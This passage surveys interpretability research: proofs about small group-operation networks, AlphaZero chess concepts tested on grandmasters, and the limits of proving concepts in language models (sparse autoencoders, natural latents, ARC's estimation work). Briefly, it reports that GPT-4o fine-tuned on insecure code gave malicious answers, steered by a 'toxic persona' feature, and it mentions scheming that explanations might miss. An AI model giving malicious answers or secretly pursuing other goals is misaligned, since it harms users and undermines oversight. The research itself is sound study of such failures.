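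Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that send 1 to 3". Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. The first permutation sends 1 to some number j, and the second sends some number i to 5. The combination sends 1 to 5 exactly when i = j. The neuron can test this by assigning the first permutation a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j, and the second the negative of the value for i. The two values add up to zero exactly when i = j. Enough tests like this identify the combined permutation.

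Much of the evidence fits both explanations. The trace that Chughtai and colleagues describe counts the items that ab and c send to the same place, which is also the number of cosets of this kind that ab and c share. Scores that match the trace could therefore come from either multiplying matrices or counting cosets.

Stander and colleagues examined the neurons in 228 networks they had trained on permutations of five or six items. Over 99% of the neurons grouped their inputs by coset to some degree. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simple case of even and odd permutations.

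Stander and colleagues also altered the networks to test their explanation. Reversing the sign of the values for only one of the two permutations reduced the accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. The coset explanation predicts this, because values that cancelled before both signs were reversed still cancel afterwards. The neurons in these networks replace negative totals with 0, and when the researchers made them output the absolute value of the total instead, the networks' loss fell. They argue that the matrix explanation does not predict this. Although the networks were very small and the researchers knew the task perfectly, they found it extremely difficult to be confident in their conclusions.

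### Using proofs to compare the explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the disagreement with compact proofs. They wanted to know which explanations were good enough to produce a proof of a network's accuracy that was faster than exhaustive testing. The speedup itself wasn't needed, since exhaustive testing of one of these networks takes about two seconds.

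They also proposed an explanation based on what they called ρ-sets, which are sets of vectors that each permutation rearranges within the set. For permutations of five items, a typical ρ-set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and a permutation moves the points the same way it moves the items. Wu and colleagues proved that a function on permutations comes from a ρ-set exactly when it has both Chughtai and colleagues' matrix pattern and Stander and colleagues' coset pattern. Both teams were therefore right about the individual neurons, but neither had worked out precisely how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

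The new explanation also accounts for why, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, networks learn one representation much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the more common representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

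To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a description of the network in the terms of that explanation. The program must never overstate the network's accuracy, even if the description is false. It builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly, then calculates the right answer's lead over the wrong ones in the idealised network's scores and a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from those. If the lead is bigger than the limit, the real network must also be right. For ρ-sets, the idealised network is symmetric, so a single run gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

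In tests on 100 networks, the bound from cosets was always 0%. The bound from ρ-sets averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing the ρ-set bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for exhaustive testing.

Wu and colleagues then examined the networks where the bound had failed and found that many did not match the ρ-set explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for a whole group of neurons varied between them. In others, some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither problem. All 100 networks have the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so checking only for these patterns would not have revealed that about half of the networks did not match the explanation.

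Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs replace a sum with an approximate integral, as in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). That paper notes that Nanda and colleagues never explained how neurons that can only add inputs and cut off negative totals produce the cosines that the Fourier method needs. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper's answer is that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up many narrow strips. This explanation led to a limit on the network's error whose calculation time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

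The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Wu and colleagues point out that a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. The published bounds also compare ρ-sets only with cosets. Wu and colleagues have no measured result against the matrix explanation. They argue against it because it leaves the calculations in the neurons unexplained.

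A tight bound is much stronger evidence. For about half of the networks, the proof shows that the network is accurate and that its scores stay close to those of an idealised network built from ρ-sets. That is more than anyone has proved about the network Nanda and colleagues studied. Unlike the knot theorem, this result is about the networks themselves. Changing a network and watching the effect, as Stander and colleagues did, seems to be a weaker test, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they made the same changes to a network they knew did not fit the coset explanation.

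The test also requires no familiarity with ρ-sets, since anyone can run the program. But people had to discover ρ-sets first, and a tight bound does not rule out a different explanation that works equally well.

### Attempts to reach larger models

Compact proofs may be a general way to grade explanations of neural networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method applies to any account of a network's mechanism and favors accounts that are both accurate and simple. In practice, researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each type of network and task.

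*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations in many layers of a model as combinations of a few features from a fixed list. Given a crosscoder, a proof can go through the model one layer at a time. The possible error after each layer is the previous layer's error multiplied by the most that the new layer could magnify it, plus the error the new layer adds.

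The paper applies this to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. It obtains useful bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from interactions between features. To keep the proof short, the method treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature accounts for only 30% of the neuron's input from all features, on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this share to 80% but made its reconstruction of the model's activations about 20% worse. The paper does not fully treat attention layers, and it presents its measure of interactions, rather than the bounds, as its main contribution.

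Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds on the accuracy of whole networks with about 8,300 weights, and Wu and colleagues did the same for networks with a single hidden layer. The model with 33 million parameters is far larger and seems to be the largest for which anyone has published a bound of this kind, but the bound covers only parts of it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for provable guarantees about circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour.

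The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is also trying to use estimates instead of proofs. An estimate does not have to allow for the worst case. For the 100 random errors, a researcher could assume that they are unrelated and estimate their total at around 10. This estimate would be wrong if the errors reinforced each other, and the reader would have no warning.

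*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. The paper's method instead calculates from the weights how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that it never runs the network. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. The paper conjectures that reasoning from the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's performance, provided that one also knows how training produced the weights. It acknowledges that this conjecture is bold, because it implies that one could predict how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

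Networks with random weights have not learned anything, so the result does not yet help to explain a trained network. ARC is working on trained networks, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the methods cannot be of practical use unless they work on trained networks. Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple algorithmic tasks, which ARC offers as challenging tests of methods for explaining networks in full.

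## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero

The rules of chess are as exact as those of arithmetic, and every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, but for most positions nobody knows which. Researchers who find an unfamiliar idea in a chess program therefore need another way to check it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught such ideas to four of the world's strongest players and measured whether the players got better at a set of puzzles.

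The ideas came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without any human games. Given a position, its neural network estimates the result and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search program uses these numbers to explore sequences of moves and replies, and chooses the most promising one.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts emerge in the network during training. They looked only for concepts that players had already named, so their study could not find new ones.

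### From lines of play to a concept

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of activations. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, including layer 19, which has 16,384 activations. They represent a concept as a vector with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that representing concepts this way is a strong assumption, and that they would miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

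To find a vector without labelled examples, the researchers compare the line that the search chose with one that it rated clearly worse. If an idea lies behind the chosen line, the idea's score should be higher at each step of that line than at the same step of the rejected one, or lower if the idea is to avoid something. Many vectors meet this requirement, so the researchers take the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most of the weights to zero.

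Suppose a layer has only three activations. Along the chosen line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 4), and along the rejected line they are (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 4, 2). The first activation is the same in both lines, and the third is lower in the chosen line at the first step and higher at the second. Only the second activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so the vector (0, 1, 0) separates the lines. Schut and colleagues also add rejected lines that branch off later, which makes it less likely that the vector reflects noise or a mixture of several ideas.

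To find complicated ideas, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The versions differ by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one would score about 61% in a match between them.

### Two filters

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student network was the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

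Fifty passes through a small set of prototype positions brought the student to a level that ordinary self-play takes 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter measures novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's games produce, and from the same number of patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

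The filter doesn't need a person to judge whether a concept is new, which avoids the problem that any description in words will resemble ideas players already have. But it depends on a sample of human games, so a concept could pass because grandmasters rarely reach positions that call for it, even if a good coach would recognise it.

### Four grandmasters

All four players hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never gave the players labels for the concepts.

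| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match a second score of 7 out of 15. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, gave the second score as 44%, or 7 out of 16, and the published table seems to mix the two counts.

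In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3 on the ninth move, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first. Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the pawns around Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. White gives up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the resulting position but would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

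Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move and leads to a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the connection between the two puzzles is perhaps unclear. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term aims, though they warn that this description may not capture it fully. They also linked the vector to human-labelled concepts such as space and recapture. But nobody has defined the concept explicitly, the way mathematicians defined the natural slope. It exists only as a vector and a set of examples, so there is no conjecture to prove.

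### What the improvement shows

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one. They describe no control group of players who solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after seeing its lines for unrelated positions. They accept that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, but argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway.

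That is a reasonable reply, but their experiment with the student network gives some reason for doubt. Training on the prototypes of one concept also raised the student's score on random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so the prototypes evidently taught more than that concept. Each grandmaster could have been their own control by also solving puzzles, before and after the lessons, on a concept the lessons left out. Any gain on that concept would have measured the priming.

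The statistics are also weaker than they appear. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the average) of 0.12. But if the net gain was 11 puzzles, with 8 concepts up, 2 down and 3 unchanged, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7 as the published figures imply. It probably still isn't pure chance.

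A puzzle counts as solved when the player picks AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned to repeat one of AlphaZero's mistakes would score higher. Schut and colleagues checked AlphaZero's evaluations by having it play the positions out against itself, which might not expose a mistake it makes as both White and Black. Their preprint describes a puzzle with several viable moves and another case where a grandmaster disputed a drawing move. The reason to trust AlphaZero's moves is that it plays far better than any person, and the players' scores are not further evidence that the moves are good.

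The scores are evidence that very strong players can learn something from these puzzles that helps them find AlphaZero's moves. As with a proof, the players did not need to know the concept beforehand, but the test covers only the positions in the puzzles and treats AlphaZero's moves as correct without checking them.

### Why chess concepts are so hard to prove

Chess has a finite number of positions, and the rules on repetition and on long stretches without a capture or pawn move eventually end every game. In principle, a computer could therefore work backwards from the final positions and label every position as won, lost or drawn for the player to move. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. All other positions are drawn.

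Computers have done this for endgames with few pieces, and chess players call the results tablebases. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by the chess website, reports that the tables for all seven-piece endgames took five months to generate, using two machines, one of which had 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory. (Kings and pawns count as pieces here.)

Eight-piece endgames are only partly solved. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for a large subset of practical eight-piece positions, which take up 63 tebibytes. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* explains that positions with opposing pawns are easier because when two pawns block each other, one can only get past by capturing, which leaves a seven-piece endgame that existing tables already solve.

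Each extra piece can stand on dozens of squares, so the number of possible positions grows very quickly. After the queen sacrifice in the puzzle above, there may still be 26 pieces on the board. A single middlegame position can be proved to be winning if there is a forced checkmate. The proof is a list with a winning answer to every defence, which certifies the win just as a Lyapunov function certifies that one system is stable. But AlphaZero's ideas mostly lead to long-term advantages, for which there is no such list.

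An advantage also has no exact meaning. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) points out that "better" and "worse" no longer apply to a position covered by a tablebase, because it is simply won, drawn or lost. If moving the bishop to e3 or to g5 leads to a draw with perfect play, a complete solution of chess would rate the two moves as equal, even if one were much harder for any real opponent to answer. The solution could settle whether White is lost without the pawn on h6, but it could not confirm that White is "better" with it, unless that meant a forced win.

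### What a solved endgame could prove

Researchers could test a concept against exact values in endgames for which tables exist. They would first have to choose a claim to test about the concept's vector. For example, they could claim that whenever the vector gives one of AlphaZero's candidate lines a higher score than another at every step, the first line leads to a result at least as good. A program could check this for every position in an endgame, and the record of that check would be a proof, as it was for the network that adds modulo 113.

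Even this would be slow in a large endgame. In the forum post *Tablebase suggestion*, Kryukov (2026) counts 64,513,180,757,427 legal positions in the endgame of rook, bishop and pawn against rook, knight and pawn, which is only the 59th largest eight-piece endgame. If a program needed 10 milliseconds for each position, 1,000 processors would take about 20 years. An endgame with five or six pieces would be much more manageable.

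Schut and colleagues did not check AlphaZero's lessons against the proven results in endgame tablebases. They removed by hand the positions that tablebases already solve, so every answer in the study is AlphaZero's judgement. Marking some endgame puzzles against the tablebases would have shown whether the lessons made the players' moves more accurate or only more like AlphaZero's. At least some chess programs can misjudge endgames. ChessBase describes one in which a program running at full speed rates Black as only slightly better, although the tablebases show that Black is winning.

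A proof about endgames would show very little about a concept meant for the middlegame. An endgame counterexample would refute the claim that the concept is right in every position, but chess players rarely claim that much. When they say that a knight on the edge of the board is badly placed, they expect exceptions. Proving the concept right in endgames would not show that it is right in middlegames, because the positions are so different. With few pieces left, for example, a king is often safe enough to join the fight, so an idea about weakening the pawns in front of it may not apply. Proving that a concept is right in, say, 90% of middlegame positions of a certain kind would require defining the kind and knowing the true value of each position, and at present nobody can do either for the concepts in the study.

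### Concepts that players cannot learn

Testing concepts by teaching them leaves out any that people cannot learn. Correct play can be very hard to follow, as in the longest seven-piece win, where Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, according to Lichess. Endgame tables give the right move at every point, but a grandmaster could study the whole sequence without learning an idea that helps in any other position.

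A falling score is therefore hard to interpret. The concept may be wrong, or right but too difficult, or four examples may be a bad way to teach it. Since no two grandmasters studied the same concept, nobody can tell whether another player would have learned it. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects those moves.

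*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It studies a different program, a transformer with 270 million parameters, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops towards amateur level at Chess960, a version that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. AlphaZero may not have this weakness, but the result suggests testing its concepts in Chess960 positions too, since an idea that works only in positions reached from the usual setup may be closer to a memorised pattern than to a general concept.

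The evidence about learning from machines covers many more people in Go than in chess. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, and credits the improvement to players breaking away from traditional strategies. This finding makes it more plausible that experts can learn new ideas from such programs, but the study did not test any particular idea.

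*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the AlphaZero study pioneering and notes that few researchers have used the knowledge in strong chess programs to teach people. The paper uses reinforcement learning to choose puzzles that help players learn, with methods that can handle billions of recorded interactions. Data on that scale could show which puzzles people learn from far more reliably than a test with four grandmasters, but it would not show what idea is behind a puzzle or whether that idea is correct.

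## Why proof rarely reaches concepts inside language models

Chess has exact rules, so a computer can at least prove the outcome of its endgames. Language models work with text on any subject, and researchers who look inside them find patterns that they label "sarcasm", "legal writing" or "toxic persona". Nobody has defined these labels precisely enough to prove that a pattern matches one.

### What the proved cases had in common

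The proofs about knots, permutations, newforms and dynamical systems all depended on four conditions.

1. Every object in the statement had an exact definition. Two mathematicians cannot disagree about the length of a permutation unless one of them has miscounted.
2. Anyone could calculate the right answers without the network. Software computed the signatures of 1.7 million knots without any help from machine learning.
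3. The statement was true or false whatever the network did. The knot theorem would still hold if Davies and colleagues had deleted their network.
4. Mathematicians already had theory to build on, such as Gordon and Litherland's 1978 theorem about signatures or the trace formula for newforms.

The theorems about networks that do arithmetic are an exception to the third condition, since their truth depends on the network.

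| Case | Exact definitions | Answers calculated without the network | True whatever the network does | Theory for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot signature and natural slope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the set L and some other cases |
| Murmurations | Yes | Yes | Yes | For newforms, and partly for elliptic curves |
| Lyapunov functions | Yes | Yes, by checking V | Yes | Yes |
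| Accuracy of arithmetic networks | Yes | Yes | No | For very small networks |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | For the rules, not the concepts | Only in small endgames | Yes, for claims about moves | No |

### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of activations. Pythia-160M, a small public model, uses 768 numbers per token. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things, so looking at them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single layer, rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several versions on Pythia. The standard version works like this:

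1. Subtract a fixed list of 768 numbers, b, from the activations.
2. Multiply the result by a learned matrix to get 4,096 scores.
3. Keep the 40 highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining score by its own learned direction, which is also a list of 768 numbers. Add up the results and add b back.

Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and b until the final sum is as close as possible to the original activations. Researchers call each direction a feature, and call it active on a token if its score there is not zero. Training uses no labels. To label a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the texts where its score is highest and decides what they have in common, so the label again depends on recognising something familiar.

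In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI described one such feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Other researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after such training. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a retrained model's activations made them less common.

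The direction has an exact definition because it is a list of numbers, but the phrase "toxic persona" has no exact definition. Nobody can calculate whether a passage shows a toxic persona, so people or other models have to judge, and they disagree. The claim that the direction produces malicious answers is about GPT-4o and may be false for the next model. There is also no theory of personas from which a proof could start.

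### A theorem about the world

A theorem about personas, if modelled on the knot theorem, would state the idea that the feature suggests without mentioning GPT-4o. For example, it might state that writers who give malicious advice on one subject also tend to do so on others. This may well be true, and it might explain why the model generalised from insecure code to other kinds of malice. But it is a claim about people that no axioms imply, so someone would have to test it by collecting data on writers.

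"Malicious" also needs a definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, describes the same problem with "harm", which it calls a vague predicate because people disagree in some borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed. A researcher could settle every case with an arbitrary rule, such as calling a text toxic if it contains a word from a fixed list, but any theorem would then be about the list. With Lean, a reader can compare a formal statement with a definition that mathematicians already accept, but toxicity has no such definition.

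Some features have labels with exact definitions. For example, researchers can check a feature that responds to Arabic script against the Unicode standard, which assigns every character to a script. But Unicode covers Arabic script because people already had the concept. Unfamiliar concepts are the least likely to have an exact definition, yet they are the ones for which a test that doesn't depend on familiarity would be most useful.

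### A theorem about every input

Another option is to make the statement entirely about the network and avoid vague words. One such statement is that, for every text of 20 tokens, adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction raises the probability that the next token is on a given list of insults. This is exact, and a computer can check it for any single text.

Checking every 20-token text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ such texts, or about 10⁹⁴. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ texts per second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A compact proof could in principle avoid checking every text, but the bounds for the language model with 33 million parameters covered only single layers of neurons.

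The statement is also probably false, because a single string on which the probability falls would refute it, and nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ texts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. Mathematicians repaired the first knot conjecture by adding the injectivity radius, but nobody knows of a similar quantity that identifies the strings on which a language model behaves strangely.

### A theorem about typical text

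A more natural claim would be that the probability rises on at least 95% of typical texts. This requires a formal description of typical text, and every way to write one has a drawback.

The simplest way to prove something about a concept inside a language model is to choose a finite collection of texts and test the claim on all of them. This is a proof, like the exhaustive test of the network that adds modulo 113, but the theorem covers only the texts in that collection.

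Drawing texts at random from a larger source gives a more general result. If researchers test 10,000 independently drawn texts, a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured share will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but it covers only the source of the texts, and what people type into a chatbot changes from month to month. Some users also deliberately look for inputs that cause trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

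Sampling can also miss rare events. If none of the 10,000 texts causes a certain failure, its rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

A third way is to define typical text as whatever another language model generates. The definition is exact, but the theorem is then about that model's output, which may differ from what people write.

### When two training runs must find the same features

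Some researchers have proved identifiability theorems about sparse autoencoders. These give conditions under which training can have only one outcome. The strongest version assumes that the activations are sums of true hidden features and shows that the autoencoder must recover them.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result of this kind even when nobody knows how many features there are. The proof requires, among other conditions, that no data point contain more than a fixed number of features and that there be at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery under extreme sparsity, in the limit where each activation contains at most one feature. The autoencoders for Pythia are far from that limit, with 40 features per token. Nobody can check either theorem's basic assumption in a real model, because there is no independent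 list of the true features.

Nelson and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, identifiability. They call an autoencoder identifiable if two training runs on the same data give almost the same features and scores, apart from their order and sign. They consider this a "bare minimum", since if two runs give conflicting results, at least one must be wrong.

Two autoencoders can have the same features and still assign them different scores. Suppose there are only two activations, an autoencoder may use two features at a time, and it has learned the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (0.8, −0.6). The activations (1.4, 0.2) equal both 1.4A + 0.2B and C + D, two exact descriptions with no feature in common. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some sets of directions, every continuous rule for assigning scores has an alternative that reconstructs the activations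 equally well but uses different features on some of them.

Their main theorem rules this out under three conditions.

- Both autoencoders reconstruct almost every activation to within a small error.
- The directions that occur together are nearly perpendicular. More exactly, take all the features that are active on either of two typical inputs, and give them any scores. The squared length of the resulting sum must be within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of the squared scores.
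- The features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and with sufficiently varied scores.

In the example, if A and B are active on one input and C and D on another, the scores 1.4, 0.2, −1 and −1 give a sum of zero although their squares add up to 4, which no δ below 1 allows. When the conditions hold, the features and scores from the two runs must be close, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

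Researchers can measure the reconstruction error and estimate how nearly perpendicular the directions are. But Nelson and colleagues' estimate of perpendicularity is an average, and the theorem depends on the worst case. The condition on varied scores can't hold exactly in a language model. It requires the scores to spread continuously over some region, but a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible activations.

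To see how much the theorem helps in practice, Nelson and colleagues trained four versions of the autoencoder several times each, on synthetic data built from 4,096 known directions and on Pythia's activations. Each version in the table adds one change to the one above it. The table shows the overlap they report between the active features in two runs, converted to an approximate number out of 40.

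| Version | Error, synthetic data | Shared active features, synthetic data | Error, Pythia | Shared active features, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.447 | 8 | 0.166 | 23 |
| Allows negative scores | 0.318 | 26 | 0.177 | 31 |
| Favours nearly perpendicular directions | 0.318 | 26 | 0.179 | 28 |
| Calculates scores in several steps | 0.001 | 40 | 0.148 | 22 |

On synthetic data, the last version has almost no error and the two runs agree almost perfectly, as the theorem predicts. On Pythia, the same version has the lowest error and the least agreement. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee becomes strong only as the error approaches zero. The error on Pythia is 0.148, which is not small for activations of length 1, so the theorem guarantees very little about these autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the training process, which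 can end in different solutions.

If repeated runs always found the toxic persona direction, this would show that the feature was not an accident of one run's random starting point, even if nobody had the concept beforehand. It would not show that "toxic persona" was the right name for the feature.

### Concepts that other models must share

Another way to show that a concept is not a quirk of one model is to prove that other models must have it too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the hidden variables in another, whatever those are.

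Suppose that both models assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each model's hidden variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That is, once we know the hidden variable, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The theorem is that the first model has its guarantee exactly when its hidden variable can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas, which can be measured in any part of the container and accounts for nearly everything that distant parts have in common.

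The condition is necessary because the second model could have X₁ itself as its hidden variable. If the first model's variable has to be a function of the second model's variable, whatever that is, then X₁ must determine it, and by the same argument so must X₂. The condition is sufficient because anything that can be worked out from each part alone is common to both, and the second model's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common.

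A toxic persona is not a natural latent in this sense. If X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a story, they also share a subject, a language and character names, which the persona doesn't account for. But a more general theorem in the same paper places weaker conditions on the concept. If each half reveals the persona, any set of hidden variables that accounts for everything the halves share must determine the persona. The second model would then have to contain the concept, although it might be spread over thousands of features.

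This result is attractive because it doesn't require naming anything, but its assumptions are hard to check in a real model. The theorem requires two models to assign exactly the same probabilities to text, which language models never do, and its approximate version loosens only the other conditions. To test whether a model's variables account for everything the halves share, a researcher would also need to know how much the halves share, which again requires a formal description of text.

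The approximate guarantee can also be too loose for a rare concept. Wentworth and Lorell measure its error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. They tested no real networks, but they work through an example in which someone tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in the first batch. They calculate that the coin's bias determines this result to within about 0.12 bits, which is useful because the result has one bit of uncertainty. A persona that appears in 1% of texts has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so an error of 0.12 bits would guarantee nothing.

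### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that proofs will be out of reach for most trained networks, and aims instead to formalise the reasoning that mathematicians use when they believe something they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from the principle of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives an argument that they are related. The paper defines a heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates a quantity and takes such arguments into account, but leaves finding a good one as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably 5% too high, it should already have lowered it.

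A researcher at ARC, speaking personally, illustrates the approach with prime factors. Give a whole number the score +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. Suppose we want to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, and 100 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of −10. Sampling gives an estimate of −0.1, assuming the other numbers resemble these. ARC's method starts by presuming that scores are equally likely to be +1 or −1 and are unrelated to each other, so the 100 scores are no evidence about the rest. Its estimate is then −10 divided by a billion, which is almost zero.

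This caution matters more for a trained network than for prime numbers, because training shapes the network to look good on the inputs that people check. Its behaviour on those inputs may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on other inputs.

For the toxic persona feature, the aim would be to estimate from GPT-4o's weights how often the feature activates on typical text. ARC would still have to learn from samples what people write. The ARC researcher finds this acceptable because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, but says the group has spent very little time on the problem. A trained network also has structure that a simple estimate would miss, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure.

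Researchers can test estimates for common behaviours by comparing them with a large sample. This test is impossible for behaviours too rare to appear in any sample, where estimates would be most valuable. Jacob Hilton of ARC reports in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using a model's internals estimated rare outputs better than simple sampling did. His team then moved on to simpler networks with random weights.

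*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of a model can cover only some of its behaviour, and that it is unclear what would make the explanation include scheming (secretly working towards a different goal) when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance. In a 2026 comment on the post, someone who had returned to ARC says the group now has much clearer answers to most of the questions the post raises.

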